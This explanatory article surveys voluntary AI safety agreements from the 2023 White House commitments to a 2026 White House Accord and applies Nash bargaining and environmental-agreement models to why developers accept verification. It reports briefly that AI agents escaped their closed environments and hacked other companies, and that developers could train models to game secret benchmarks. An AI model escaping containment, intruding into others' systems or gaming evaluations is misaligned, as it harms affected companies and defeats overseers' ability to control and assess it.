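# Voluntary safety agreements between AI developers and governments: why developers accept verification

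## What is a voluntary safety agreement, and what have developers signed?

A voluntary safety agreement is a public or signed promise about safety practice that an AI developer makes to a government without being legally required to. Since 2023, companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to let government specialists or other outsiders run their own tests, and to report the risks they find. The most recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a single page on internal controls and outside audits that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

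Governments usually obtain safety checks by paying for them or by withholding permission until they are done. A defence contractor admits inspectors because its government contract requires it. Drug makers cannot approve their own medicines, and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). An AI developer that signs a voluntary safety agreement receives no payment or licence in return, and it could release the same model without signing.

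Developers may still gain indirectly. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the biggest incentive is that companies want people to use their technology. People do so more readily, he said, when they trust the product and the firm behind it. He added that many employees are themselves worried about the risks because they work with models more advanced than any the public has seen. Developers may also hope to prevent a stricter law. The government does not provide these benefits and cannot guarantee them.

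Verification is different from oversight, though officials and journalists often use the words interchangeably. Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether the developer has kept a promise or whether a safety claim is true. For example, a government laboratory might receive a model before release and measure how well the model finds flaws in software. The laboratory's task ends when it reports its findings. Oversight is continuing supervision with some power to demand changes, such as an aviation regulator's power to ground a fleet. None of the agreements described below gives a government official the power to hold back a model.

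Each agreement can also be divided into a promise (what the developer undertakes to do), a check (how somebody finds out whether it did so) and a consequence (what happens to the developer if it did not). Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. If nobody outside the company sees the results, the promise has no check. If a government institute discovers that the company skipped the tests, but the company can still release the model without penalty, there is a check but no consequence. And if the company promised only "robust" testing, even an inspector with full access might be unable to tell whether it had kept its promise.

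The table compares the main texts on these points.

| Text and date | Who agreed | What developers promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | Seven companies, then eight more | Testing by staff and outside experts before release, sharing of information on risks, protection of unreleased models, public reports on what models can do | The company, with outside testers it selects | No stated penalty |
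| Bletchley testing pledge, November 2023 | Governments and leading developers at the summit; no signed contract | Cooperation with governments in testing new models before and after release | Government testing bodies | No stated penalty |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at launch | A published safety framework with risk thresholds; no development or deployment if risks cannot be kept below them | The company, with outsiders where it involves them | No stated penalty |
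| Testing agreements with the US institute, August 2024, widened May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research | The institute, now called CAISI | No stated penalty |
| Executive order of June 2026 and testing framework of August 2026 | Trump signed the order; developers choose whether to take part | Access for the government up to 30 days before release | The National Security Agency and other agencies | No penalty for staying out |
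| The Accord, September 2026, with dates added in December | Trump and six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, a committee of its board | No stated penalty; possible action for deceptive conduct |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, President Joe Biden announced the first White House commitments, made by seven companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Eight more joined that September. The companies committed to red-teaming by both their own staff and outside experts. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model), and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. The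 commitments covered fairly specific subjects, but verification was weak because each company picked its own outside testers and decided for itself how much testing was enough.

The companies said they intended these commitments to hold until regulation on the same matters came into force. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that officials recognised at the time that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". Biden therefore followed the pledges with an executive order, which Trump overrode after taking office.

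In November 2023, the emphasis moved from testing by companies to testing by governments. The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments and developers present accepted that both had a role in testing new models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society. The summit's chair published a statement recording this agreement, but no company signed it and it set no fixed period of access. The statement gave government testers a basis for seeking access to models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British body that tests frontier models, still depends on developers agreeing to give it access, and no British statute requires them to.

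The strongest promise in any of these texts is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia adopted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework that set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Keeping that promise could mean giving up a product, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The companies also agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other bodies take part in the assessment, but did not promise to involve them. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what a company publishes to judge whether it has kept its commitments.

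The US testing agreements are narrower but better verified. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit inside the Commerce Department, made separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release and to work with it on ways of measuring and reducing risks. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and widened the arrangement in May 2026. It provides pre-deployment testing, in which a government body or other outsider tests a model before the public can use it. This is verification in the full sense because someone other than the developer runs the tests. It stops short of oversight because the institute can tell a developer about a problem, but the developer decides what to do about it. The terms of each contract determine how much the testers may see and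 publish. Sanger calls the institute "a bit player" in the debates of 2026 and describes its British counterpart as far larger and more powerful.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Trump's first step was an executive order of 2 June 2026 that invites developers to share their most powerful new models with the government before wider release. The government would have the models for up to 30 days before then, according to The Strategist's *Not regulation. Not even oversight. Trump’s AI order won’t be enough* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) says officials are to use that time to identify and address cybersecurity threats.

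The order mainly concerns cybersecurity. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, describes how the testing should work. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, develops classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models with the Treasury, the national standards institute and the agency that protects civilian networks. The NSA also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and falls within the scheme for government review before release.

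The executive order requires the NSA and its partners to build a testing process, but it leaves developers free to stay away. A voluntary safety agreement therefore comes about only when a company accepts the invitation. The commentary in Just Security treats this as the order's main flaw, since a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". That is true of every text in the table, but it matters more here. If the purpose is to catch a model with dangerous hacking abilities before its public release, a single developer that declines can defeat that purpose, whatever its rivals do. The Strategist denies that the order amounts even to oversight, which is correct on the definition given above, because the NSA may measure a model but the order gives it no power to delay one.

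The detailed rules went into a separate framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished it but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. In September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

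There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact cyber benchmarks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a published list of what the NSA looks for would interest hostile governments. Those reasons hardly apply to the participants' duties, such as how early they must hand over a model or what they must do if the NSA finds something alarming. As long as those terms are secret, people outside government and the participating companies cannot tell what a developer has promised or whether it has kept its promise.

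### The Accord's four layers

The Accord is a short public text subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists those who signed beside Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. (The White House has since listed xAI under the name SpaceX.) Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 White House commitments.

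The signatories describe four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas named include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company is also to ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
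- **An internal team.** Staff with the necessary authority make sure that the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems are working, and that the company fixes what they find.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company remedies any faults.

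Only the external auditor provides verification. The controls and the internal team belong to the developer, so their reports are self-assessments, though its managers may find them useful. The board committee comes closest to oversight, because it is responsible for getting faults fixed and a board can give orders to a chief executive. But its members are directors of the company they supervise. Although the president signed the document, it gives the government no role in any of the layers.

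The value of the audit then depends on who the auditor is and what standard they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Listed companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law prescribes accounting standards and punishes auditors who sign false accounts. AI audits under the Accord have no comparable legal backing, and the signatories have undertaken to write the standards themselves in regular meetings. State law may fill part of this gap. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the audit clause with new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

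It is also not entirely clear how closely the outsider will be involved in a company's work. Mehta describes an independent evaluator inside the companies, and Sanger describes outside experts embedded in the development process who can blow the whistle if something goes wrong. Sanger considers this the only way the Accord goes beyond the 2023 commitments. The audit clause is worded more loosely than either account. A company could satisfy it with an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works within the company with access to its internal systems and staff. The company could probably also satisfy it by hiring a consultancy that visits once a year and reads documents.

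### "Believe" and "should" against "will" and "shall"

The sharpest criticism of the Accord's language comes from a former negotiator at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the federal committee that reviews foreign investment for risks to national security. CFIUS can let a transaction go ahead on conditions, which it writes into agreements with the companies. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the negotiator explains that the law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, and both monitorable and enforceable. These requirements correspond closely to the promise, the check and the consequence.

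The negotiator first objects to the Accord's verbs. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator argues that a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because no fact could ever show such a sentence to be false. A company that never hires an auditor has not contradicted the sentence, since it may still believe that each company should hire one. If the sentence had read "each company will hire an external auditor", or "shall hire", the same conduct would clearly be a breach.

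The firmest promise comes near the end of the page, where the companies say they "will" meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This promise may carry a legal risk that the vaguer ones do not. Crowell & Moring warns that joint standard-setting by rivals can raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

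The objection holds for the sentence that introduces the four layers, but it is too severe on the page as a whole. In the closing lines that The Western Journal quotes, the signatories call the controls and audits critical whether or not anyone requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Here they are speaking about their own conduct rather than what companies in general ought to do. But they give no date or measure, so a signatory with no auditor in 2030 could still describe itself as committed to finding one. The companies had used firmer language earlier in Seoul, where developers undertook not to deploy a model under stated conditions. The negotiator also considers the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

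The comparison with CFIUS is also limited, because CFIUS has leverage that the White House lacked in September. A company negotiates with CFIUS to get clearance for a transaction, which the president can block if the company refuses the conditions. The committee's lawyers can therefore insist on "shall". All six signatories could have gone on releasing models without the Accord, so it could include only terms that all six were prepared to sign.

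Wording also affects how easily a company can be held legally accountable for breaking a commitment. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against deceptive trade practices. Mehta told WBOI that a company may be deceiving the public in this sense if it publicly commits to something and then fails to do it. He described FTC action as the primary means of enforcement he knew of. To prove deception, the agency needs a statement that turned out to be untrue, and that is much easier to show for a dated promise to hire an auditor than for a declaration of belief.

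### The dates of 3 December 2026

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set the first deadlines under the Accord. The table lists these deadlines as CNA (2026) reported them from the White House statement.

| Step | Date | Verb in the report | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | Commitment |
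| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | Commitment |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | Commitment, to an announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" | Commitment |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "will aim" | Aim only |

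Press accounts have blurred the difference between the verbs. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies "will aim" to all the measures, but in the White House sentences that CNA quotes, the phrase applies only to the board meeting. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken an undertaking, whereas one whose board committee has not met by the end of January will have missed a target. The distinction matters because the board meeting is the only step in the schedule at which anybody reviews a company's compliance with the Accord as a whole.

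The commitments are modest, and a company could meet every date on the schedule before any outsider had examined a model. The companies must engage an auditor by the end of the year, but Faisal points out that there is no deadline for completing an audit. They must announce a process for their internal controls, which is less than having the controls in operation. The published schedule doesn't define the "critical areas" these controls are to cover. The standards due in January are internal company minimums.

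Even so, the December statement partly addresses the CFIUS negotiator's objection. The earlier wording was "We believe each company should" work with an auditor. The companies have now agreed to hire one by a set date, and an observer can establish whether they did. The companies still select and pay the auditors, and the consequences of breaking the agreement have not changed. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that announces the deadlines and describes the accord as nonbinding, though the report adds that the meeting gave the agreement more weight. As of 4 December 2026, none of the deadlines had arrived.

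### The case for the text

The White House defends the Accord as an alternative to new legislation. According to Baker Botts, the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation because it wants to promote AI development in the United States. It prefers what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing". Trump and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, have stressed that they will enforce existing laws strictly against bad conduct. This is a coherent position in which companies prevent harm through their own controls, existing laws deal with harm that occurs, and no new statute slows American developers.

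No layer of the Accord lets one company inspect another. The signatories will meet to discuss standards, but each otherwise polices itself with the help of an auditor it has hired. The page the president signed therefore does not match his statement to reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other".

The signatories make a more limited claim. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to robust controls and several layers of review, and said that this should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. He also described the Accord as a starting point for industry standards. The signatories leave room for later legislation, writing that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier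 AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the document as a path towards a standard of self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step". Londono holds that other questions about the governance of frontier models remain open.

The claim that this is a starting point is somewhat persuasive, because methods for auditing a frontier model are far from settled. Mehta expects the companies to spend the coming months and years working out how to implement the layers so that they address real safety problems. A law passed in September 2026 would have had to prescribe methods that testers were still developing, or leave the choice of methods to a regulator. It is quicker to add detail to a page of principles than to a law, and the Accord gained five dated steps in nine weeks.

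The experience of the previous three years counts against this. Sanger writes that, by the companies' own accounting, the layered warning systems developers had built by 2026 clearly failed during a summer when AI agents escaped their closed environments and hacked into other companies. People discovered almost all of these cases only afterwards. Two of the Accord's layers, the internal controls and the internal team, are of the kind that had already failed to stop those incidents. The Accord therefore depends heavily on the outside auditor. The signatories have agreed when to hire one, but so far they have not publicly agreed what the auditor may see, whom the auditor may tell, or what a company must do after a bad report.

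## How can it pay to make a concession and receive nothing in return?

A developer that admits outside testers gives up staff time, some secrecy and perhaps weeks of sales, so it is worse off than before. Bargaining theory instead compares the agreement with what will happen if the developer refuses. A tenant who accepts a rent increase is poorer than last month, but she may be better off than if she had refused and had to move. Similarly, if refusing makes a strict law more likely, the developer cannot simply choose to go on as before.

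The disagreement point is what each party expects to get without an agreement. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both prefer to that outcome, and if there are none, neither has a reason to sign. A background threat is the chance that a law, a lawsuit or some other compulsion will follow if there is no voluntary agreement. The threat lowers what the developer expects to get by refusing, so the developer will accept terms it would otherwise reject.

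### Nash's solution

A bargaining range usually contains many possible agreements, and the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for selecting one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described each agreement by two numbers, u₁ and u₂, which measure how much each party values it. If d₁ and d₂ are the values of no agreement to the same two parties, the solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

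(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Each bracket is one party's gain over the disagreement point. Nash derived the product from four conditions that he thought a reasonable bargain should meet. The parties do not settle on terms when other terms would suit both better. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. The outcome does not change if options they would not have chosen are removed, or if either party measures its satisfaction on a different scale.

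In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned to these objects, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Jack kept the knife, the gains would be more equal, at 6 and 7, but their product would be only 42.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions produces a unique solution that differs from Nash's. Nash also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. His formula is therefore better as a benchmark than as a forecast of real negotiations.

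### A worked example

In this invented example, a government wants a developer to accept verification. All amounts are in millions of dollars. The strictness of verification, s, runs from 0 (no outside checks) to 100 (the regime the government would write into law). Verification costs the developer s and is worth 1.5s to the government. Without an agreement, the government will seek a law of strictness 100, which passes with probability 0.4. The attempt has a political cost of 15, whether or not the law passes.

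If talks fail, the developer expects to lose 0.4 × 100 = 40, so it will accept any strictness up to 40. The government expects 0.4 × 150 − 15 = 45 from seeking the law. An agreement must be worth at least as much, which requires a strictness of at least 30. The bargaining range therefore runs from 30 to 40, and Nash's product is:

(40 − s) × (1.5s − 45)

The product is largest at the midpoint, where s = 35. The developer gives up 35 instead of an expected 40, so it gains 5. The government receives 52.5 instead of 45, so it gains 7.5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also gives 35 here, because the two sides trade gains at a constant rate. An observer who compared only the developer's positions before and after signing would see that it had given up 35 and received nothing.

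The joint gain comes from the political cost of 15 that the government avoids by not having to pass a law. If that cost were zero, the range would shrink to a single point, 40, and neither side would gain by agreeing. The cost determines the range's width, and the chance of a law determines its position.

| Chance that the law passes | Most the developer accepts | Least the government accepts | Nash's solution |
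|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a probability of 0.1, the law is worth 15 to the government on average, which equals the cost of trying to pass it. Nash's solution has fallen to 5. Below 0.1, the government would lose by trying, so the threat of a law gives a developer that knows this no reason to accept any strictness above 0. The two could still sign an agreement, but only if it required nothing costly of the developer.

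### Which threats count

The figure of 35 depends on the assumption that the government automatically seeks the law if talks fail. In reality, it could also keep talking. The law would then be an outside option, something a party can get by leaving the negotiation, and economists treat outside options differently.

Under the outside-option principle, an outside option affects an agreement only if the party would really take it. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and would normally take $50 each, but one of them could get $30 elsewhere. Her partner can reasonably ignore the $30, since she would not leave an offer of $50 to collect it. If she could get $60 elsewhere, he would have to match it. A common practice is instead to put the outside option straight into Nash's formula as the disagreement point, which would give her $65 in the $30 case. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked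 and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle against this practice and found that the principle predicted the results well by comparison.

Applied to the worked example, the principle favours the developer. The developer loses nothing from deadlock, so it would be content to keep talking indefinitely. The government would leave if it were sure of getting less than 45, so the developer has to offer a strictness of 30, but no more. The solution is therefore at the bottom of the range instead of in the middle. A government that wants a strictness of 35 or more has to make failed talks lead automatically to legislation, perhaps by setting a deadline after which a bill goes forward.

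The outside option principle is less secure than it once seemed. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea studied a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. They found that, without further restrictions on their behavior, rational parties could settle on many prices other than the predicted one, and could reach agreement only after costly delays. It is therefore safer to predict the bargaining range than a specific point within it.

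Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat a party would rather not carry out works only if the party has committed itself, either by giving up the freedom to back down or by ensuring that it would be penalized for doing so. Having fewer choices can therefore strengthen a negotiator. For example, an American administration whose negotiating position is fixed by legislation can, according to Schelling, hold firm more convincingly than one that is free to take the best deal available. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier solution to situations involving threats.

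Commitment can restore a threat that is too weak on its own. If the law in the example has a 0.08 probability of passing, the government would lose 15 by attempting it and gain 12 on average, so it would not try. But suppose the president has publicly promised a bill if the talks fail, and dropping it would do him more than 3 in political damage. He would then go ahead, and Nash's solution would rise from 0 to 3. The danger is that the talks might fail anyway, and he would have to fight for a law he did not think worth the effort.

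### The model of Segerson and Miceli

The worked example simplifies an economic model of pollution agreements. In Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), a regulator negotiates with a firm over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they do not agree, legislation follows with a fixed probability. The regulator wants what is best for society as a whole. An agreement can save money because the firm chooses its own methods and the regulator avoids administrative costs.

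An earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997), reports that with one firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. A higher probability of legislation generally produces a larger cut in pollution, and a high enough probability may bring the cut to the best level for society. The worked example gives the same result for probabilities of 0.1 and above. It differs below 0.1 because the government in the example decides whether to seek the law, whereas Segerson and Miceli take the threat as given.

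The savings from flexibility also widen the range of agreements both sides would accept. If complying with the law cost the developer a fifth more than equally strict voluntary verification, the developer would accept up to 48 instead of 40, and the Nash bargaining solution would be 39. Agreement would then be possible even if legislation had no political downside.

Bargaining power determines where in the range the parties settle. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, represent it by a weight α between 0 and 1. In Nash's product, they apply α to the regulator's gain and 1 − α to the firm's. The solution in the worked example becomes 30 + 10α, so the government gets 30 with no bargaining power and 40 with all of it. Raising the chance of the law from 0.4 to 0.8 moves the solution from 35 to 75. In this case, therefore, skilful negotiators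 matter much less to the government than a credible prospect of legislation.

Even a good agreement may be far from the best policy. A law with a strictness of 100 would produce a net gain of 50 for both parties combined, or 35 after the political cost of passing it. The agreement, with a strictness of 35, produces 17.5. Attempting to pass the law produces only 5 on average, because the attempt usually fails. The agreement is therefore better than the government's realistic alternative, but half as good as a law that was certain to pass. Fleckinger and Glachant find the same pattern. Their agreement is less strict than the ideal law, but both sides value its certainty and the regulator avoids the effort of legislating.

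Economists disagree about how far to trust this result. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, modelled green and polluting lobbies competing to influence the legislature, and still found that an agreement always emerges and improves welfare. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, could not rule out agreements that raise costs and reduce welfare. Much depends on who negotiates for the public. Fleckinger and Glachant attribute the benefit in their model to a benevolent regulator, who would refuse any agreement worse for society than trying to legislate. An official who mainly wanted the publicity of signing an agreement might accept less than 30.

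### When the government promises nothing

In these models, the firm does receive something in return. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, notes that in a negotiated agreement the government usually makes a concession too, such as a guarantee not to impose mandatory standards. The AI agreements described above contain no such guarantee. In that respect they resemble what Fleckinger and Glachant call self-regulation, in which a firm acts first and the regulator remains free to act as it likes.

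A one-sided concession of this kind can backfire. Suppose the developer adopts verification of strictness 20 before any talks begin, and the chance of a law stays at 0.4. The developer now bears a cost of 20 even if the law fails, so its expected cost without an agreement rises from 40 to 52. This weakens its bargaining position, and Nash's solution rises from 35 to 47.

The developer gains from the concession only if it makes a law less likely, and in this example the probability of a law would have to fall below 0.25. Fleckinger and Glachant explain why it might fall. A regulator has to gather evidence and persuade legislators, and it will put less effort into this when a law would add less to what the firm already does. The developer therefore benefits from a weaker campaign for legislation without any official having to promise it.

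A concession made for nothing in return is better for the firm than for the public. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm regulates itself before negotiating only when the regulator has enough bargaining power, and the eventual agreement is then weaker than it would otherwise have been. A weak regulator might serve the public better if it could not make agreements, because the firm would still improve its conduct to discourage legislation. These results hold only if the regulator's effort affects whether a law passes. If effort affects only how strict the law is, self-regulation does not change social welfare.

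### Private information, several firms and repeated demands

The model leaves out a good deal, including what the parties do not know about each other. Suppose the government can make one final offer. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer would find a law more expensive than an agreement and would accept up to 48, and a 30% chance that the developer's limit is 40. A demand for 40 is sure to succeed and is worth 60 to the government. A demand for 48 is worth 72 if the developer accepts and 45 if it refuses, an average of 63.9, so the government does better to demand 48. The talks then fail 30% of the time, although in those cases both sides would have preferred an agreement at any strictness between 30 and 40. A developer whose true limit is 48 also has a reason to claim that it is 40.

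Dongkyu Chang, an economist at City University of Hong Kong, shows that private information can also cause delay. In his model, a seller doesn't know how much a buyer values a product or how attractive the buyer's outside option is, and with some probability the two take time to agree. Delay would suit an AI developer more than most bargainers, because the developer can keep releasing unverified models in the meantime. Talks can also fail because the parties judge the threat differently. If the developer puts the chance of a law at 0.25 and the government puts it at 0.4, the developer will offer at most 25 and the government will insist on 30.

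When there are several developers, each would prefer that the others make the concession that prevents the law. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Suppose six equal firms share the costs in the worked example, so that each expects to lose about 6.7 if the government seeks the law. The government offers not to seek it if the firms' strictness totals 30. Five firms can provide this at a cost of 6 each, which is less than their expected loss, while the sixth pays nothing. If one of the five left, the other four would have to pay 7.5 each and would give up. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, similarly find that when an industry faces a possible emissions tax, part of it still has an incentive to take part despite free-riding.

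The comparison with pollution is limited because five factories can make up for a sixth by cutting their emissions further, whereas more thorough tests of five companies' models will not reveal a dangerous ability in a sixth company's model. A government concerned about the most dangerous model therefore needs every developer to sign, which strengthens the most reluctant developer's bargaining position. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, calls this the "toughest firm principle": the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

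Relaxing the assumption that the government keeps its word damages the argument most. The government in the example could still seek the law after signing an agreement at a strictness of 35. The law would raise strictness by a further 65, which is worth 97.5 to the government, so an attempt with a 0.4 chance of success would bring an expected gain of 39, more than the 15 the government would lose by trying. A developer that foresaw this would expect to lose 35 plus 0.4 × 65, or 61, by signing. It would not sign, because its expected loss from refusing is only 40.

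The government could cause this problem without legislating, by using the same threat to demand a second agreement. Nash's solution would then be 56. The developer has a reason to sign at 35 only if it expects the demands to stop there. They might stop because signing reduces legislators' interest in the subject. Once the chance of a law is below about 0.15, a further attempt is no longer worthwhile. Otherwise the government must have another reason to keep its promise, such as needing the developer's cooperation in future.

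### Gains outside the example

Verification brings the developer in the worked example no benefit except protection from a law. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reports that some scholars consider voluntary approaches most effective when a strong regulatory threat accompanies them. But a threat is not always necessary. In her earlier work on food safety, Segerson gives the condition under which a firm will adopt safety measures when the government offers no subsidy and threatens no law. With slightly altered symbols, it is:

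(B₁ − B₀) + (h₀ − h₁) × L ≥ C

Here B₁ and B₀ are the firm's earnings with and without the measures, including the value of public goodwill. The chances of an accident with and without them are h₁ and h₀, L is what an accident would cost the firm, and C is the cost of the measures. The concession pays for itself if the extra earnings and the reduction in expected losses together cover C.

Credibility belongs in the first bracket because it brings the public trust that Mehta described. Customers can seldom judge a model's safety for themselves, so the gain depends on whether they believe the checks. Segerson expects little goodwill for a firm that only obeys a law. If an agreement brought the developer in the worked example goodwill worth 12 that a law would not, the developer would accept a strictness of up to 52 instead of 40. With no law in prospect, it would accept up to 12.

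Lower risk of harm belongs in the second term, but L includes only what the firm would lose. An accident with one developer's model could injure people who never used it and damage confidence in every other developer. Each firm therefore has too little reason to prevent such an accident on its own, though all of them might gain by taking precautions together. Segerson's condition also leaves out rivals. A developer that delays a release for testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, but it would lose far fewer if the competitor delayed too.

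## Did fear of regulation bring developers to sign?

In the bargaining model, a developer accepts burdensome verification because refusing would make a law more likely. If that explains the real agreements, the companies should have faced a credible prospect of a law when they signed, and signing should have made that law less likely. It also matters how much the promises required beyond existing practice, because a company needs no threat to promise what it already does.

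### Firms that act before a law does

Economists have studied this motive mainly in polluting industries. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that citizens who want a law must spend time and money organising for it. A firm can prevent such a campaign by voluntarily cutting its pollution until a law would add too little to justify the effort. The firm deters its opponents by making them better off, whereas a company trying to keep a competitor out of its market usually invests in ways that would make the newcomer worse off.

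In the last section's invented example, the law was worth 150 to the public and had a 0.4 chance of passing, so a campaign for it was worth 60 before costs. Suppose the campaign costs 45 instead of 15. Campaigners would still go ahead, because they would expect to gain 15, and the developer would expect to lose 40. Now suppose the developer adopts verification of strictness 25 beforehand. The law would add only 75 units of strictness, and a 0.4 chance of that is worth 45, which is no more than the campaign costs, so campaigners would gain nothing by going ahead. The developer loses 25 instead of an expected 40, and the public gets verification worth 37.5 instead of an expected gain of 15.

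The same tactic fails at the original campaign cost of 15, because the developer would have to accept a strictness of 75 to make the campaign pointless, far more than the 40 it stood to lose. If the campaign cost more than 60, nobody would start one and the developer would have no reason to concede. Forestalling a law therefore helps the developer only when a campaign is expensive for opponents, but not so expensive that they would give up anyway.

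Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that a growing threat led firms to reduce their releases. The measure is imperfect because a place with many conservationists also has many customers, employees and neighbours who dislike pollution, and a firm might want to please them even without a threat of regulation. The same problem arises with AI, and there are far fewer AI companies to compare.

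### 2023: an executive order on the way

The seven companies that signed the White House commitments on 21 July 2023 knew that the government intended to go further. In its fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration announced that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had presented a framework for regulating and encouraging AI weeks earlier, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act. The FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI that month, according to Tech Brew (2023).

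Officials stated their plans publicly. White House chief of staff Jeff Zients said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that the government would need legislation to gain "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". He told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the White House would use every federal means available to enforce the commitments, although it had no exact plan.

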